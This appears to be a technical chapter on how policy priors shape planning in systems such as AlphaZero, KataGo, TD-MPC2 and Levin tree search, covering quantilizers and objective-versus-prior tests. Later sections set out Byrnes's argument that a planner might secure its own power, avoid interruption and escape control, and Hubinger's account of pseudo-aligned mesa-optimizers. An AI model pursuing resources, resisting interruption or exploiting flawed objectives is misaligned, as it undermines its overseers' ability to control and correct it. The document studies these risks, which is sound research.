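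To find out which error is responsible in a particular position, an engineer can force the search to spend a large share of its simulations on the neglected move. If the move's search value rises above the favourite's, the prior was keeping the search from exploring it enough, and a longer search or a wider set of candidates should help. If the value stays low although the move is good, the error is in the values or in the search below that move, and adding the move to the candidates won't be enough. The test requires someone to know the right move already, which is why so much of the clearest evidence comes from solved games, composed puzzles and small mazes.

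## Widening or narrowing the candidate set

An engineer who knows the right move can force a search to examine it, but during training no one knows which of the moves with low prior probability are good. The search therefore has to simulate many of them, most of which are bad. Several methods loosen the prior in this way, with different drawbacks. Keeping the search narrow can also make sense, because a network's evaluations are often least accurate for moves with low prior probability.

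### Noise and temperature

During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of each search:

$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(a) + \varepsilon\,\eta(a),$$

where p is the network's prior and η is a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. KataGo does the same with ε = 0.25, according to Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. On a full-size Go board, the distribution's parameter is 0.03, which is so small that most of the noise lands on about a dozen moves at a time.

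In a training search of 800 simulations, a move whose estimated value is 0.2 below the leader's needs a prior of about 0.55% to get a visit. By a rough calculation, the noise lifts a move with a prior of 0.1% over that threshold in one search out of 27. In most of the others, it lowers the move's prior by about a quarter. The noise applies only at the root, so if a plan needs two unlikely moves, the second still has its ordinary prior.

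Random noise now makes up a quarter of the prior's weight, so a move with a 90% prior drops to about 68%. Trudeau and Bowling point out that the program then trains on games played by a weaker policy, which slows its improvement. Programs normally switch the noise off in matches. KataGo also switches it off for three-quarters of the moves in its training games and chooses those moves with short searches. Only the remaining moves, which use noise and longer searches, supply training examples.

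Gumbel MuZero dropped the noise because its guarantee of improvement holds without it for a fixed network. But noise also affects which positions the network learns from. Unverzagt (2023), in *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, added noise back to a Gumbel MuZero agent for tic-tac-toe, and the trained agent made 3.6 times fewer bad decisions.

Another way to loosen the prior is to raise its temperature T:

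$$p_T(a) \propto p(a)^{1/T}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the policy prior. KataGo uses 1.03 at the root, which, with two moves, raises the less likely one's prior probability only from 1% to 1.14%, but the effect builds up over training. If the two moves are equally good and the prior copies the search's visit shares exactly in each round of training, the logarithm of their odds halves in about 23 rounds. This keeps the prior from settling on one of two equal moves for no reason.

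Unverzagt used a temperature above 1 to choose the agent's moves after each search, which made them more random. Each training game starts with these moves and switches to normal play at a random turn. The agent learns new values only from the part after the switch, so the random moves don't distort them. The average number of bad decisions across all possible tic-tac-toe positions fell from 340 to 0.8.

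### Forced playouts in KataGo

Noise can give a good move its first visit, but the search may then drop it. Wu noticed in informal tests that the network's first evaluation of such a move was sometimes poor. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to every root move that has at least one:

$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{k\,P(a)\,N},$$

where k = 2, N is the number of simulations so far and P includes the noise. After 800 simulations, a move with a prior of 5% has at least nine visits and a move with a prior of 1% has at least four. The minimum grows more slowly than the search, so a bad move's share of the visits shrinks towards zero.

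The rule has no effect on a move with no visits. To make first visits more likely, KataGo sets the default value of untried root moves to the current position's value while the noise is on. Elsewhere, it lowers that default by up to 0.2.

Most forced visits go to bad moves, so a prior trained on the raw visit shares would learn to propose those moves. KataGo avoids this by pruning the visit counts before training on them. It subtracts up to n_forced visits from each move except the most visited one, as long as the move's PUCT score stays below that of the most visited move. It then removes any move left with a single visit.

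Suppose the favourite has a prior of 90% and 700 of the 800 visits, and another move has a prior of 5% and nine forced visits. If the second move's value is 0.3 below the favourite's, four of its visits stay in the training target, as many as PUCT would have given it without forcing. If its value is 0.8 below the favourite's, the move is removed from the target. If it is as good as the favourite, all nine visits stay.

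After about two days of training, KataGo was rated 1,329 Elo with forced playouts and pruning and 1,276 without them. Wu estimates that training without them takes about 1.25 times as long. He removed both together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Adding candidates as the search grows

Forced playouts need a root where every move has a branch. In Sampled MuZero, a node keeps the same small sample of actions however long the search runs. Progressive widening, an older method for problems with too many actions to list, lets the number of candidates at a node grow with its visits:

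$$k(N) = \lceil C N^{\alpha} \rceil,$$

where C and α are constants and α is between 0 and 1. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, a node considers 10 actions after 100 visits, 100 after 10,000 and 300 after 90,000. If each new candidate is an independent draw from the prior, the chance of missing an action with a prior of 1% falls from 90% to 37% and then to 5%. With a fixed sample of 16, it would stay at 85%.

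Widening the candidate set this way makes the search shallower. After 10,000 visits, the 100 candidates have averaged 100 visits each, compared with 625 each for a fixed sample of 16. Nodes deep in the tree also widen little, since a node with nine visits considers only three actions.

Progressive widening still can't reach an action with a prior of zero if every candidate is drawn from the prior, so the planner can draw some candidates without using the prior. If the hospital robot replaces one of its five draws with a route chosen uniformly at random from all three, the chance of missing the tunnel falls from 90% to 61%. This works well for three routes, but in Go a single uniform draw has only a 0.28% chance of picking a particular move. When an action controls dozens of joints, random actions are almost never useful unless the planner keeps resampling around the best of them, as TD-MPC2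 does.

### A limit on search time from the policy alone

In a PUCT search, how long an unlikely action waits depends on the estimated values as well as the prior. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced a method whose search time has a limit that depends only on the policy. Levin tree search applies to puzzles in which each action has a known result and the program can recognize a solution. It expands positions in order of increasing cost,

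$$\text{cost}(n) = \frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)},$$

where d(n) is the depth of position n and π(n) is the product of the policy's probabilities along the path to it. If a solution at depth d has probability q, the search finds a solution within about d/q expansions. (The exact limit counts the starting position as a step, which makes little difference.)

To prove the bound, let c be the lowest cost of any solution. Every position the search expands before finding that solution has a cost of at most c, so a path that ends at depth d′ with probability π′ satisfies d′ ≤ cπ′. The number of positions in the tree is at most the sum of these depths over all its end points, which is at most c times the sum of their probabilities. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, so the tree contains at most c positions.

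The cost formula has to include depth. Suppose the policy gives a 50% chance of entering an endless corridor with no choices in it. Every position in the corridor has a probability of 0.5, so a search that always expanded the most probable position would follow the corridor forever and never try a solution with probability 0.25.

The limit is also fairly tight, so a low probability on the solution does make the search slow. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves that the number of positions costing no more than the solution is within a factor of (A − 1)d of this limit, where A is the largest number of actions at any position. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) similarly shows that, under a modified cost, more than (θ − 1)/B positions cost at most θ, where B is the average number of actions available at those positions.

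Levin tree search does badly when a puzzle has many solutions that are each unlikely. Suppose the policy gives equal probability to both moves at every position in a binary tree, and half of the positions at depth 20 are solutions. The search expands more than a million positions before reaching a solution, while sampling random paths of that length would take two tries on average.

Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of the puzzle Sokoban. The policy network solved about two-thirds of them when it played one sequence of sampled moves. Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000. With a uniform policy in place of the network, the search solved only 88 within 100,000 expansions per level.

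*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to language models, where each action is a short piece of reasoning. A model can write too many of these to list, so the search samples three at each position. Levin tree search's guaranteed limit on search effort then covers only answers in the sampled tree, so it doesn't apply to a correct answer that the sampling leaves out. The search also stops at the first answer it reaches, even if it is wrong. It still did at least as well as depth-first search in every setting where the budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish. The largest gain was on a set of logic problems, where it raised one model's accuracy from 49.0% to 70.4%.

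### Mixing in a uniform policy

If the policy gives zero probability to one step of the only solution, d/q is infinite. Mixing the policy with a uniform one makes d/q finite. Orseau and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One averages each whole path's probability under the policy with its probability under the uniform policy. The other mixes the two policies at every step, for example by choosing evenly among all the actions 1% of the time.

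Suppose a puzzle has four actions per step and a solution 20 steps deep, and the policy gives each correct step a probability of 90%, except for some steps to which it gives zero. The search then needs at most about this many expansions:

| Steps with zero probability | No mixing | Half uniform, by path | 1% uniform, by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 330 | 190 |
| 1 | No limit | 44 trillion | 68,000 |
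| 2 | No limit | 44 trillion | 24 million |

Mixing by path at most doubles the limit, but after a single mistake by the policy, the limit is only that of a blind search. The blind-search limit grows slightly more than fourfold with each step of depth, from about 10,000 for a five-step solution to 21 million for ten steps and 44 trillion for 20. Mixing by step works much better when the policy makes an occasional mistake, since each one multiplies the limit by about 360. But if the policy is wrong at every step, even a five-step solution has a limit of 51 trillion.

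Mixing in a uniform policy at each step also increases the search effort when the original policy is right, and the increase grows exponentially with depth. A 1% uniform share adds about 20% to the effort for a 20-step solution but multiplies it by about 150 for a 500-step solution. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the uniform share as the path gets longer, which slows this growth.

Raising the temperature is usually a worse way to protect a good policy, because it lowers the probability of every correct step. If the policy gives each correct step a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly among three other actions, a temperature of 2 lowers that 90% to 63% and raises the limit for 20 steps from 165 to about 180,000. Pendurkar and Sharon prove more generally that their limit rises with temperature when the language model is accurate enough.

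In the Sokoban experiment, mixing in 1% at every step cut total expansions from 6.6 million to 5.0 million. Easier levels took more expansions, but the hardest took fewer. The policy had learned only from levels it could solve without search, so it was least reliable on the hard ones.

### When more candidates lead to a worse choice

When a planner relies on a learned model or value function, widening its search also gives it more chances to find a plan that looks good only because of an error in that model or function. Unlike a puzzle solver, the planner usually can't check each solution it finds.

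Suppose a planner samples action sequences whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Its model scores nearly all of them correctly, but one in 1,000 is worthless and gets a score of 100. The planner picks the sequence with the highest score.

| Sequences sampled | Average score of the choice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
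| 1,000 | 67 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0 |

The planner's own scores improve with every increase in the number of samples, but its real performance peaks at around 30 samples and then collapses.

A policy prior can help here by keeping the planner away from unfamiliar actions, whose unreliable value estimates hurt Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search. If only one in 100,000 of the prior's proposals were overrated, the planner could sample 1,000 proposals and still choose a sequence worth 9.9 on average. Unverzagt found a small example of such an error in tic-tac-toe, where an agent trained without extra exploration wrongly rated a losing move as good and played it in a position that perfect play never reaches.

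Errors of this kind matter less in training than in a match, because acting on an overrated move in training can correct the value function. This is a good reason to search widely in training and more narrowly afterwards. Unverzagt's tic-tac-toe agent made 2.1 times fewer bad decisions in test play when he set the Gumbel noise to zero, so that the search considered the moves with the highest priors instead of a random sample. However, tic-tac-toe is a tiny game, and the agent had already explored it thoroughly.

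### Planners that stay near the policy or the data

Some planners limit how far their choices can move from a policy. LOOP does this with a method called actor-regularized control. Its ideal distribution y over action sequences maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim y}[J(\tau)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(y, p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad y(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,e^{J(\tau)/\eta},$$

where τ is a sequence, J is its score, p is the learned policy and η sets the price of leaving it. In practice, LOOP approximates y by sampling sequences and reweighting them. Staying near the policy also reduces the policy mismatch, which TD-M(PC)² does by constraining the prior instead.

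The right η depends on the size of the scoring errors, because a penalty strong enough to resist large errors also makes the planner respond very little to small, genuine gains. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.1% to a sequence with a mistaken score of 100, while all the others score about 10. The planner gives that sequence less than half of the probability only if η is above about 13. At that setting, a real improvement of one point raises a sequence's odds by only 8%.

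Errors matter even more when the planner has only a fixed set of recorded data, since it can't try an overrated action during training and learn that it is bad. *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) keeps the candidates close to the recorded behaviour. A policy that imitates the data proposes each action, and the planner adds some noise. It then averages the resulting sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns. The model then mostly makes predictions about situations similar to those it learned from. The drawback, as with the hospital robot and its tunnel, is that the planner is unlikely to propose a route that the drivers in the recordings never took.

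### Penalizing uncertainty in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 has an optional safeguard that leaves the prior and the sampling alone and changes only the scores. Hansen and colleagues tested it on an agent that had learned 80 tasks from fixed data, where they expected errors for actions that the data rarely covered. The agent has five value networks. At each step of a candidate sequence, the planner subtracts

$$u = c \cdot \mathrm{mean}(\hat{q}_1, \ldots, \hat{q}_5) \cdot \mathrm{std}(\hat{q}_1, \ldots, \hat{q}_5),$$

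where the q̂ are the networks' estimates, std is their standard deviation and c sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one sequence has an average estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 104 with a standard deviation of 8. Counting only the penalty at the end of the sequence, the planner ranks the second higher at c = 0.001 (about 103 to 100), but the first higher at c = 0.01 (99 to 96).

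| Strength c | Average score on 80 tasks (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5 |
| 0.001 | 58.1 |
| 0.01 | 62.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.1 |

A moderate penalty raised the score by 5.5 points, while a strong one made the planner too cautious and lowered it by 12. Hansen and colleagues offer these results only as a suggestion for further work. Spieler and Behnke's penalty may have lowered TD-MPC2's scores because their agents had learned by acting and so had already had a chance to correct some of their errors.

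Hansen and colleagues multiply by the mean so that one value of c works for tasks with very different rewards, but the formula doesn't fully achieve this. If all the estimates are ten times as large, the penalty is a hundred times as large. If they are negative, as with the hospital robot's travel times, the penalty changes sign and rewards uncertainty. The method also depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong, but Grupen and colleagues' separately trained networks shared many of their errors.

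### Quantilizers

An uncertainty penalty works only when some signal shows that a score may be wrong. In *Quantilizers*, Taylor (2016) proposed a way to choose actions that limits the harm from undetected errors. It starts from a distribution P over actions that people have reason to trust, such as the actions of careful human operators. A quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together hold a fraction q of P's probability, and draws one at random in proportion to P. (This q is separate from the probability of a solution in Levin tree search.) At q = 1 it samples from P itself, and as q approaches zero it approaches a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action.

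The limit on harm follows from one inequality. If y is the quantilizer's distribution, an action it has kept has a probability of at most P(a)/q, and every other action has zero. So for any measure of harm h(a) that is never negative,

$$\sum_a y(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,h(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of following P. If careful operators cause an accident in one decision out of 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes an accident in at most one out of 1,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how to measure harm. Among distributions that never give an action more than 1/q times its probability under P, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it puts as much probability as allowed on the best-scoring actions.

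In the example with the overrated sequences, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks a worthless sequence 1% of the time, and its picks have an average true value of 9.4. With q = 1%, it picks a worthless sequence 10% of the time, and the average falls to 9.0. With q = 0.1%, it always picks a worthless sequence.

A planner can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many candidates from the policy prior P and choosing at random from the top fraction q. No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under P. This limit is the same whether the planner draws 1,000 candidates or a million, so extra computing time doesn't make the choice more extreme. If the planner instead picks the best of K draws, the limit is K times, which weakens as K grows.

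### If the trusted distribution is wrong

The quantilizer's guarantee is only relative to P. If following P causes harm in 5% of decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% could cause harm in every decision without violating the guarantee. Also, no choice of q will add good actions that P lacks, even if P is safe.

A policy that imitates careful people may give a small probability to actions that none of them would take, and a quantilizer can raise that probability a hundredfold if those actions score well. The people's safety record also applies only to conditions like those they acted in.

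The policy priors of AlphaZero and TD-MPC2 are especially hard to trust as a quantilizer's base distribution, because both can learn to propose actions that the planner's value function overrates. If overrated actions rise from 0.1% to 1% of the proposals, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses only those actions.

The limit also weakens over a series of decisions. If a robot quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under P. Quantilizing once over complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at ten, provided P is trustworthy for whole plans.

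Methods that widen a search can also undermine a quantilizer's guarantee. In Sokoban, where the program could check every solution, mixing 1% of a uniform policy into the prior reduced the work by about a quarter. But a quantilizer with q = 1% that used this mixture as its trusted distribution could choose almost only random actions if those actions mistakenly received the highest scores.

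## Whether the stated objective or the prior controls behaviour

A quantilizer uses a trusted distribution to limit the objective's influence on which action it chooses. Engineers who write a reward or cost function for a planner, by contrast, usually expect it to choose whatever scores best. How far they can rely on this depends on which plans the planner never scores, which plans the objective scores equally, and how accurate the scores are.

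### The shortfall

Let A be the set of all possible plans, C the candidate set and J the explicit objective. The shortfall is

$$\max_{a \in A} J(a) - \max_{a \in C} J(a),$$

which is zero if C contains a best plan and positive otherwise. If the hospital robot scores only the main corridor and the courtyard, its shortfall is 10 seconds. With five draws from the prior, the average shortfall is 12.3 seconds, because a third of the samples contain nothing but the main corridor.

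Most planners rank candidates by an estimate of J, so they can also choose badly among the plans they have. If the planner chooses â, its total loss is

$$\max_{A} J - J(\hat{a}) = \Big[\max_{A} J - \max_{C} J\Big] + \Big[\max_{C} J - J(\hat{a})\Big].$$

The first bracket is the shortfall and the second is the selection loss. If the planner chooses the candidate with the highest estimate, and no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the selection loss is at most 2ε. In the worst case, the planner underrates the best candidate by ε and overrates the one it chooses by ε.

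Adding candidates reduces the shortfall but can increase the selection loss. In the earlier example, where one action sequence in 1,000 is worthless but scores 100, a planner with ten samples has an average shortfall of 0.9 and a selection loss of about 0.1. With 1,000 samples, the shortfall is 0.01, but the selection loss is 6.3.

### Plans that score alike

The prior can still determine the behaviour when the shortfall is zero. Suppose the hospital has two tunnels that both take 40 seconds, and one runs past the intensive care unit, where the robot's noise disturbs patients. The objective counts only seconds, so the tunnels tie. If the prior favours the intensive-care tunnel nine to one and the planner picks at random among its best-scoring draws, the robot takes that tunnel on 90% of its tunnel journeys, however many draws the planner makes. AlphaZero would take it every time after a long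 search, because that tunnel would get about nine times as many visits as the other.

The prior can also settle near-ties. For a planner that chooses in proportion to P(a) exp(J(a)/η), the log odds between two plans are

$$\ln\frac{y(a)}{y(b)} = \ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} + \frac{J(a) - J(b)}{\eta}.$$

A nine-to-one preference in the prior outweighs any advantage smaller than 2.2η. If η is one second, the planner favours the quiet tunnel only when it is more than 2.2 seconds faster.

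The prior determines more of the planner's behaviour when the objective leaves more out. A chess objective that counts only wins gives every winning move the same value, so it doesn't determine whether the program wins quickly or slowly. An engineer can break such ties by adding a term for noise or speed to the objective, but only after noticing that noise or speed matters.

### When every proposal breaks a safety limit

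Suppose the hospital limits the risk of a collision to 1% per journey and charges the robot a penalty for every percentage point above that. On a day when the courtyard is icy and the main corridor is crowded, the scores with a penalty of 100 or 1,000 seconds per point are:

| Plan | Time | Collision risk | Score, penalty 100 | Score, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 60 seconds | 4% | −360 | −3,060 |
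| Courtyard | 50 seconds | 3% | −250 | −2,050 |
| Service tunnel | 40 seconds | 0.1% | −40 | −40 |
| Wait for a nurse | 600 seconds | 0% | −600 | −600 |

Five draws from the prior miss the tunnel 90% of the time. If the sample contains only the courtyard and the corridor, and the robot has to choose one, it crosses the courtyard at three times the permitted risk. The larger penalty lowers both scores without changing the choice. An infinite penalty can make the choice worse, because both routes then tie at minus infinity and the robot may take the corridor just because the prior proposed it more often.

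If the robot may also wait for a nurse to collect the medicine, its choice depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 100, it still crosses the courtyard, because crossing scores −250 and waiting scores −600. It waits once the penalty exceeds 275 seconds per point. A planner with a hard limit would discard every plan above 1% and wait if none remained. This robot would never choose a plan it estimates to be above the limit, but it would make only about one delivery in ten by itself, because the limit rules out the courtyard without making the planner any more likely to sample the tunnel.

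More generally, if the candidate set C always includes a fixed plan b, the best candidate scores at least J(b), whatever the prior proposes. Finding a suitable b can be hard. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but often isn't for a car on a motorway or a walking robot in mid-stride. The bound on the score also accounts only for the risk that the model predicts.

### LeCun's explicit costs

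Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and formerly at Meta, has made the best-known case for letting objectives set behaviour. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent in which an actor suggests a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores them. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, carries out the first action or first few, and plans again. The cost of a state s is

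$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The IC terms form the intrinsic cost, which designers write and training cannot change. For a robot, they might cover overloads, low batteries or failing to stand up. The TC terms form a critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs and so serves as a terminal value.

LeCun argues that it is much simpler for designers to write an objective than to program a whole behaviour. Planning with an objective also works better when something unexpected happens. If someone locks the courtyard, a fixed routine may fail, while a planner can look for another route that lowers the same cost. The lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) add "guardrail" objectives, which are immutable safety terms that the planner applies to the whole predicted trajectory alongside the task objective. LeCun wants these systems to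 be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

He contrasts this with language models that produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time without planning. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is 37% for e = 1% and n = 100. The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, so it doesn't describe a model that can correct its mistakes.

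LeCun's agent also has a policy module that learns to copy the planner's optimized actions, because planning is slow and the agent's single world model can be used for only one task at a time. The module can act alone, which LeCun calls Mode-1, or supply the starting sequence of actions for planning, which he calls Mode-2. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* compares this second use with how policy networks guide search in AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero.

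In Mode-1, the agent acts without first checking the action's cost, so a guardrail has an effect only if the policy learned it from earlier plans. In Mode-2, the agent checks the cost, but a gradient search that starts from the policy's sequence, as Dream-MPC's does, may find only nearby improvements. LeCun allows for other methods, including tree search, which could search farther from that sequence.

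The score can still change when the intrinsic cost is fixed, because another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v for each task, and the critic is learned. With a short horizon, the critic can dominate the score, as the terminal value can in TD-MPC2.

### Byrnes's reply

Steve Byrnes, who works full time on how to give AI systems safe motivations, thinks the costs themselves are the main difficulty. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he points out that LeCun only sketches the intrinsic cost, and argues that nobody knows how to write one that gives strong reason to expect a highly capable agent to stay under human control or care about human welfare.

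Some of LeCun's example objectives could make an agent harder to control. If the objective penalizes a low battery and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, the agent can lower its expected penalty by securing its own power supply. Byrnes argues that removing the battery term wouldn't be enough, because many other goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid interruption.

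LeCun also suggests rewarding the agent for joy in nearby people. Byrnes guesses that an engineer might have people label video frames for joy, praise and pain, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any in its training data, and the critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. A planner that searches for low predicted costs will tend to find plans that either network wrongly scores as good. In Byrnes's example, the frozen network gives a good score to a scene where people are strapped to beds, drugged, and thanking the machine for the drugs.

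The errors that overestimated values caused in Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search are a small-scale example of this problem. Byrnes's predictions about deceit and escape from control go much further, and he supports them by reasoning from a design whose gaps he had to fill in himself. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies by proposing changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections.

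LeCun and Byrnes both assume a planner strong enough for its cost function to shape its behaviour. LeCun expects this to make the agent steerable, while Byrnes expects it to make errors in the cost function dangerous. A narrow prior weakens both conclusions because it excludes good plans that nobody demonstrated and strange plans that exploit such errors.

### Christiano on amplifying a policy

For LeCun, good behaviour comes from the costs, and the policy is a shortcut. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), considers starting with a good policy instead. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's tree search as amplifying a policy, which means using many calls to a network to reach better decisions than one call would give. Training the network to reproduce those decisions, known as distillation, makes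 the next search stronger.

Christiano worries that nobody knows where to get a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about. If some form of amplification made a policy more capable while preserving its alignment, engineers could repeat the cycle without such a reward. He thinks letting a well-intentioned policy "think longer" might work, but tree search for a simple goal in the real world would not. A reader's comment under his post suggests this is because tree search maximizes whatever utility function it has, and strongly optimizing an imperfect one doesn't preserve alignment.

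The mathematics of repeated amplification supports that comment. Suppose each search turns the prior P into a policy proportional to P(a) exp(Q(a)/η), the next prior copies it exactly, and the values Q stay fixed. After n rounds, the prior is

$$P_n(a) \propto P_0(a)\,e^{\,nQ(a)/\eta}.$$

If an action starts at 0.1% probability and its value exceeds the alternative's by η, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7 per round, and it reaches 50% after about seven rounds. With enough rounds, the objective overrides the starting policy's preferences among all actions with positive probability, unless their values are equal. Actions with equal values keep the same relative probabilities.

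Limiting how far each round of search can move from its prior doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many rounds. If each round picks the best of 16 draws and the next prior copies the outcome exactly, ten rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 16^10, or about 1.1 trillion, draws from the original policy. To keep the policy near its starting point, the planner would have to penalize departures from the original policy instead of from the latest copy.

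Other readers of Christiano's post saw problems with the rest of the cycle. One pointed out that each game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which ties the network's training to real outcomes, whereas the general method may lack such a signal while amplifying a policy. Another argued that making the learning step safe is the hardest part, because a network trained to copy good decisions may not generalize safely.

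### What a prior carries over from its training

If a prior is trained on the planner's current objective, the two should disagree mainly where the prior has learned something wrong or where several actions are equally good. AlphaZero's network can be seen as a store of past search results, and further search replaces its estimates with actual results. With unlimited search, the objective would therefore determine the program's play. At real budgets, most of the values still come from the network, so learned estimates determine much of the play. This is why the cyclic-adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched for a very long time.

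A prior trained on an earlier objective is wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose its training made each action's probability proportional to exp(Q_old(a)/α), where Q_old is the action's value under the old objective. A planner that then chooses in proportion to P(a) exp(J(a)/η) has log odds of

$$\frac{Q_{\text{old}}(a) - Q_{\text{old}}(b)}{\alpha} + \frac{J(a) - J(b)}{\eta},$$

so it in effect maximizes a weighted mixture of the two objectives. Say the hospital used to reward the robot for saving battery power, and the corridor beat the tunnel by three points, with α = 1. Now the hospital rewards speed, and the tunnel is 20 seconds faster, with η = 10 seconds. The tunnel gains two points and loses three, so between the two routes the robot still takes the corridor 73% of the time.

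A prior trained by imitation reflects whatever guided the people it copies, including considerations that no one wrote into the objective. If the human drivers avoided the intensive care unit at night and ignored the tunnel out of habit, the prior assigns low probability to night routes through the unit and to any route through the tunnel. The probabilities alone don't distinguish the precaution from the habit, and a stronger search for the fastest route overrides both.

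### A biased prior and a prior with a goal

All of these priors can distort a search without having an objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask whether a trained network could acquire an objective of its own. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

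By this definition, AlphaZero's tree search is an optimizer that programmers built on purpose. Its policy network would also be an optimizer if training had produced a search inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal goal a mesa-objective. Training selects for good results on the training objective but doesn't directly set the mesa-objective, so the two objectives can differ.

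Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, since both goals fit the training data. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. If it did so because of a mesa-objective, they would call it pseudo-aligned, meaning that its goal agreed with the training objective only on past data.

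"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from a system's actions. An observer who saw the hospital robot cross the courtyard every day while the tunnel was open might conclude that it prefers to avoid tunnels. Yet its explicit objective ranks the tunnel first, and its policy prior may have no goal and only give the tunnel a low probability because drivers seldom took it.

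An engineer gets better evidence by changing the robot's surroundings than by only watching its behaviour. Suppose the prior favours the main corridor, where the robot's charger stands, and the engineer moves the charger to the courtyard in layouts that were not in the network's training data. If the prior then favours routes to the courtyard, it is following the charger instead of repeating a familiar route. This still wouldn't prove that the prior is a mesa-optimizer, because a simple learned rule for approaching chargers could produce the same proposals. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by its internal structure, so the engineer would also have to look for a search inside the network.

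Solid evidence, including Steingrimsson's work on chess fortresses, shows that planning agents can have biased priors. Tamassia and Böhmer's maze experiments show that outdated networks can do harm, though mainly through the value function. The case that priors can have goals of their own is mostly conceptual. Hubinger and colleagues support it with an argument and hypothetical examples. The planning networks they cite, such as TreeQN, search because their designers built search into them.

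A planner would also limit the influence of such a prior. If the scores are accurate, the prior can't get a plan chosen over a better one in the candidate set. It would affect the choice by leaving plans out of that set and by breaking ties. A faulty value function has more influence because it can make the planner choose a bad plan over a good one.

### Tests that separate the two

An engineer can compare the influence of the prior and the objective by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Suppose the hospital robot samples five routes, and the engineer tries two priors and two objectives. One objective rewards speed, and the other ranks the tunnel last because of a gas leak. The table shows how often the robot takes the tunnel.

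| Prior probability of the tunnel | Objective: speed | Objective: tunnel ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 0.03% |

The prior makes a sevenfold difference to how often the robot enters the tunnel when the objective favours the tunnel. It hardly matters when the objective ranks the tunnel last, because the robot then enters only if all five actions drawn from the prior are the tunnel. The objective can therefore suppress a proposed action almost completely, but it can produce an action only when the prior has proposed it.

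Another test is to raise the search budget. If planners with different priors settle on the same plan as their budgets grow, the priors affected only the speed of the search. If they still disagree, the cause may be a tie, an action missing from a fixed sample, or a value error that keeps one search away from the better plan. To find out which, the engineer can run an exhaustive, unguided search on a small problem and score its best plan with the same J. The shortfall is the difference between that score and the score of the planner's best candidate.

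When a planner uses a learned value function, editing the reward only partly changes the objective. If an engineer edits TD-MPC2's reward but keeps the old terminal value, most of a plan's score still reflects the old objective. The robot's behaviour might barely change, and the engineer might wrongly blame the prior.

### What happened when researchers changed the objective

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, come close to the first of these tests. They took policies trained on one task, added a new reward at test time, and let an MPPI planner adjust the actions without retraining the policy. Their planner doesn't know the original reward. It scores a sequence of T actions by

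$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( r_{\text{new}}(s_t, a_t) + \omega \log P(a_t \mid s_t) \big),$$

where r_new is the added reward, P is the prior and ω sets its weight. The log-probability stands in for the old reward, because the prior gives higher probability to actions that are good for the old task. The prior thus affects both the proposals and the score.

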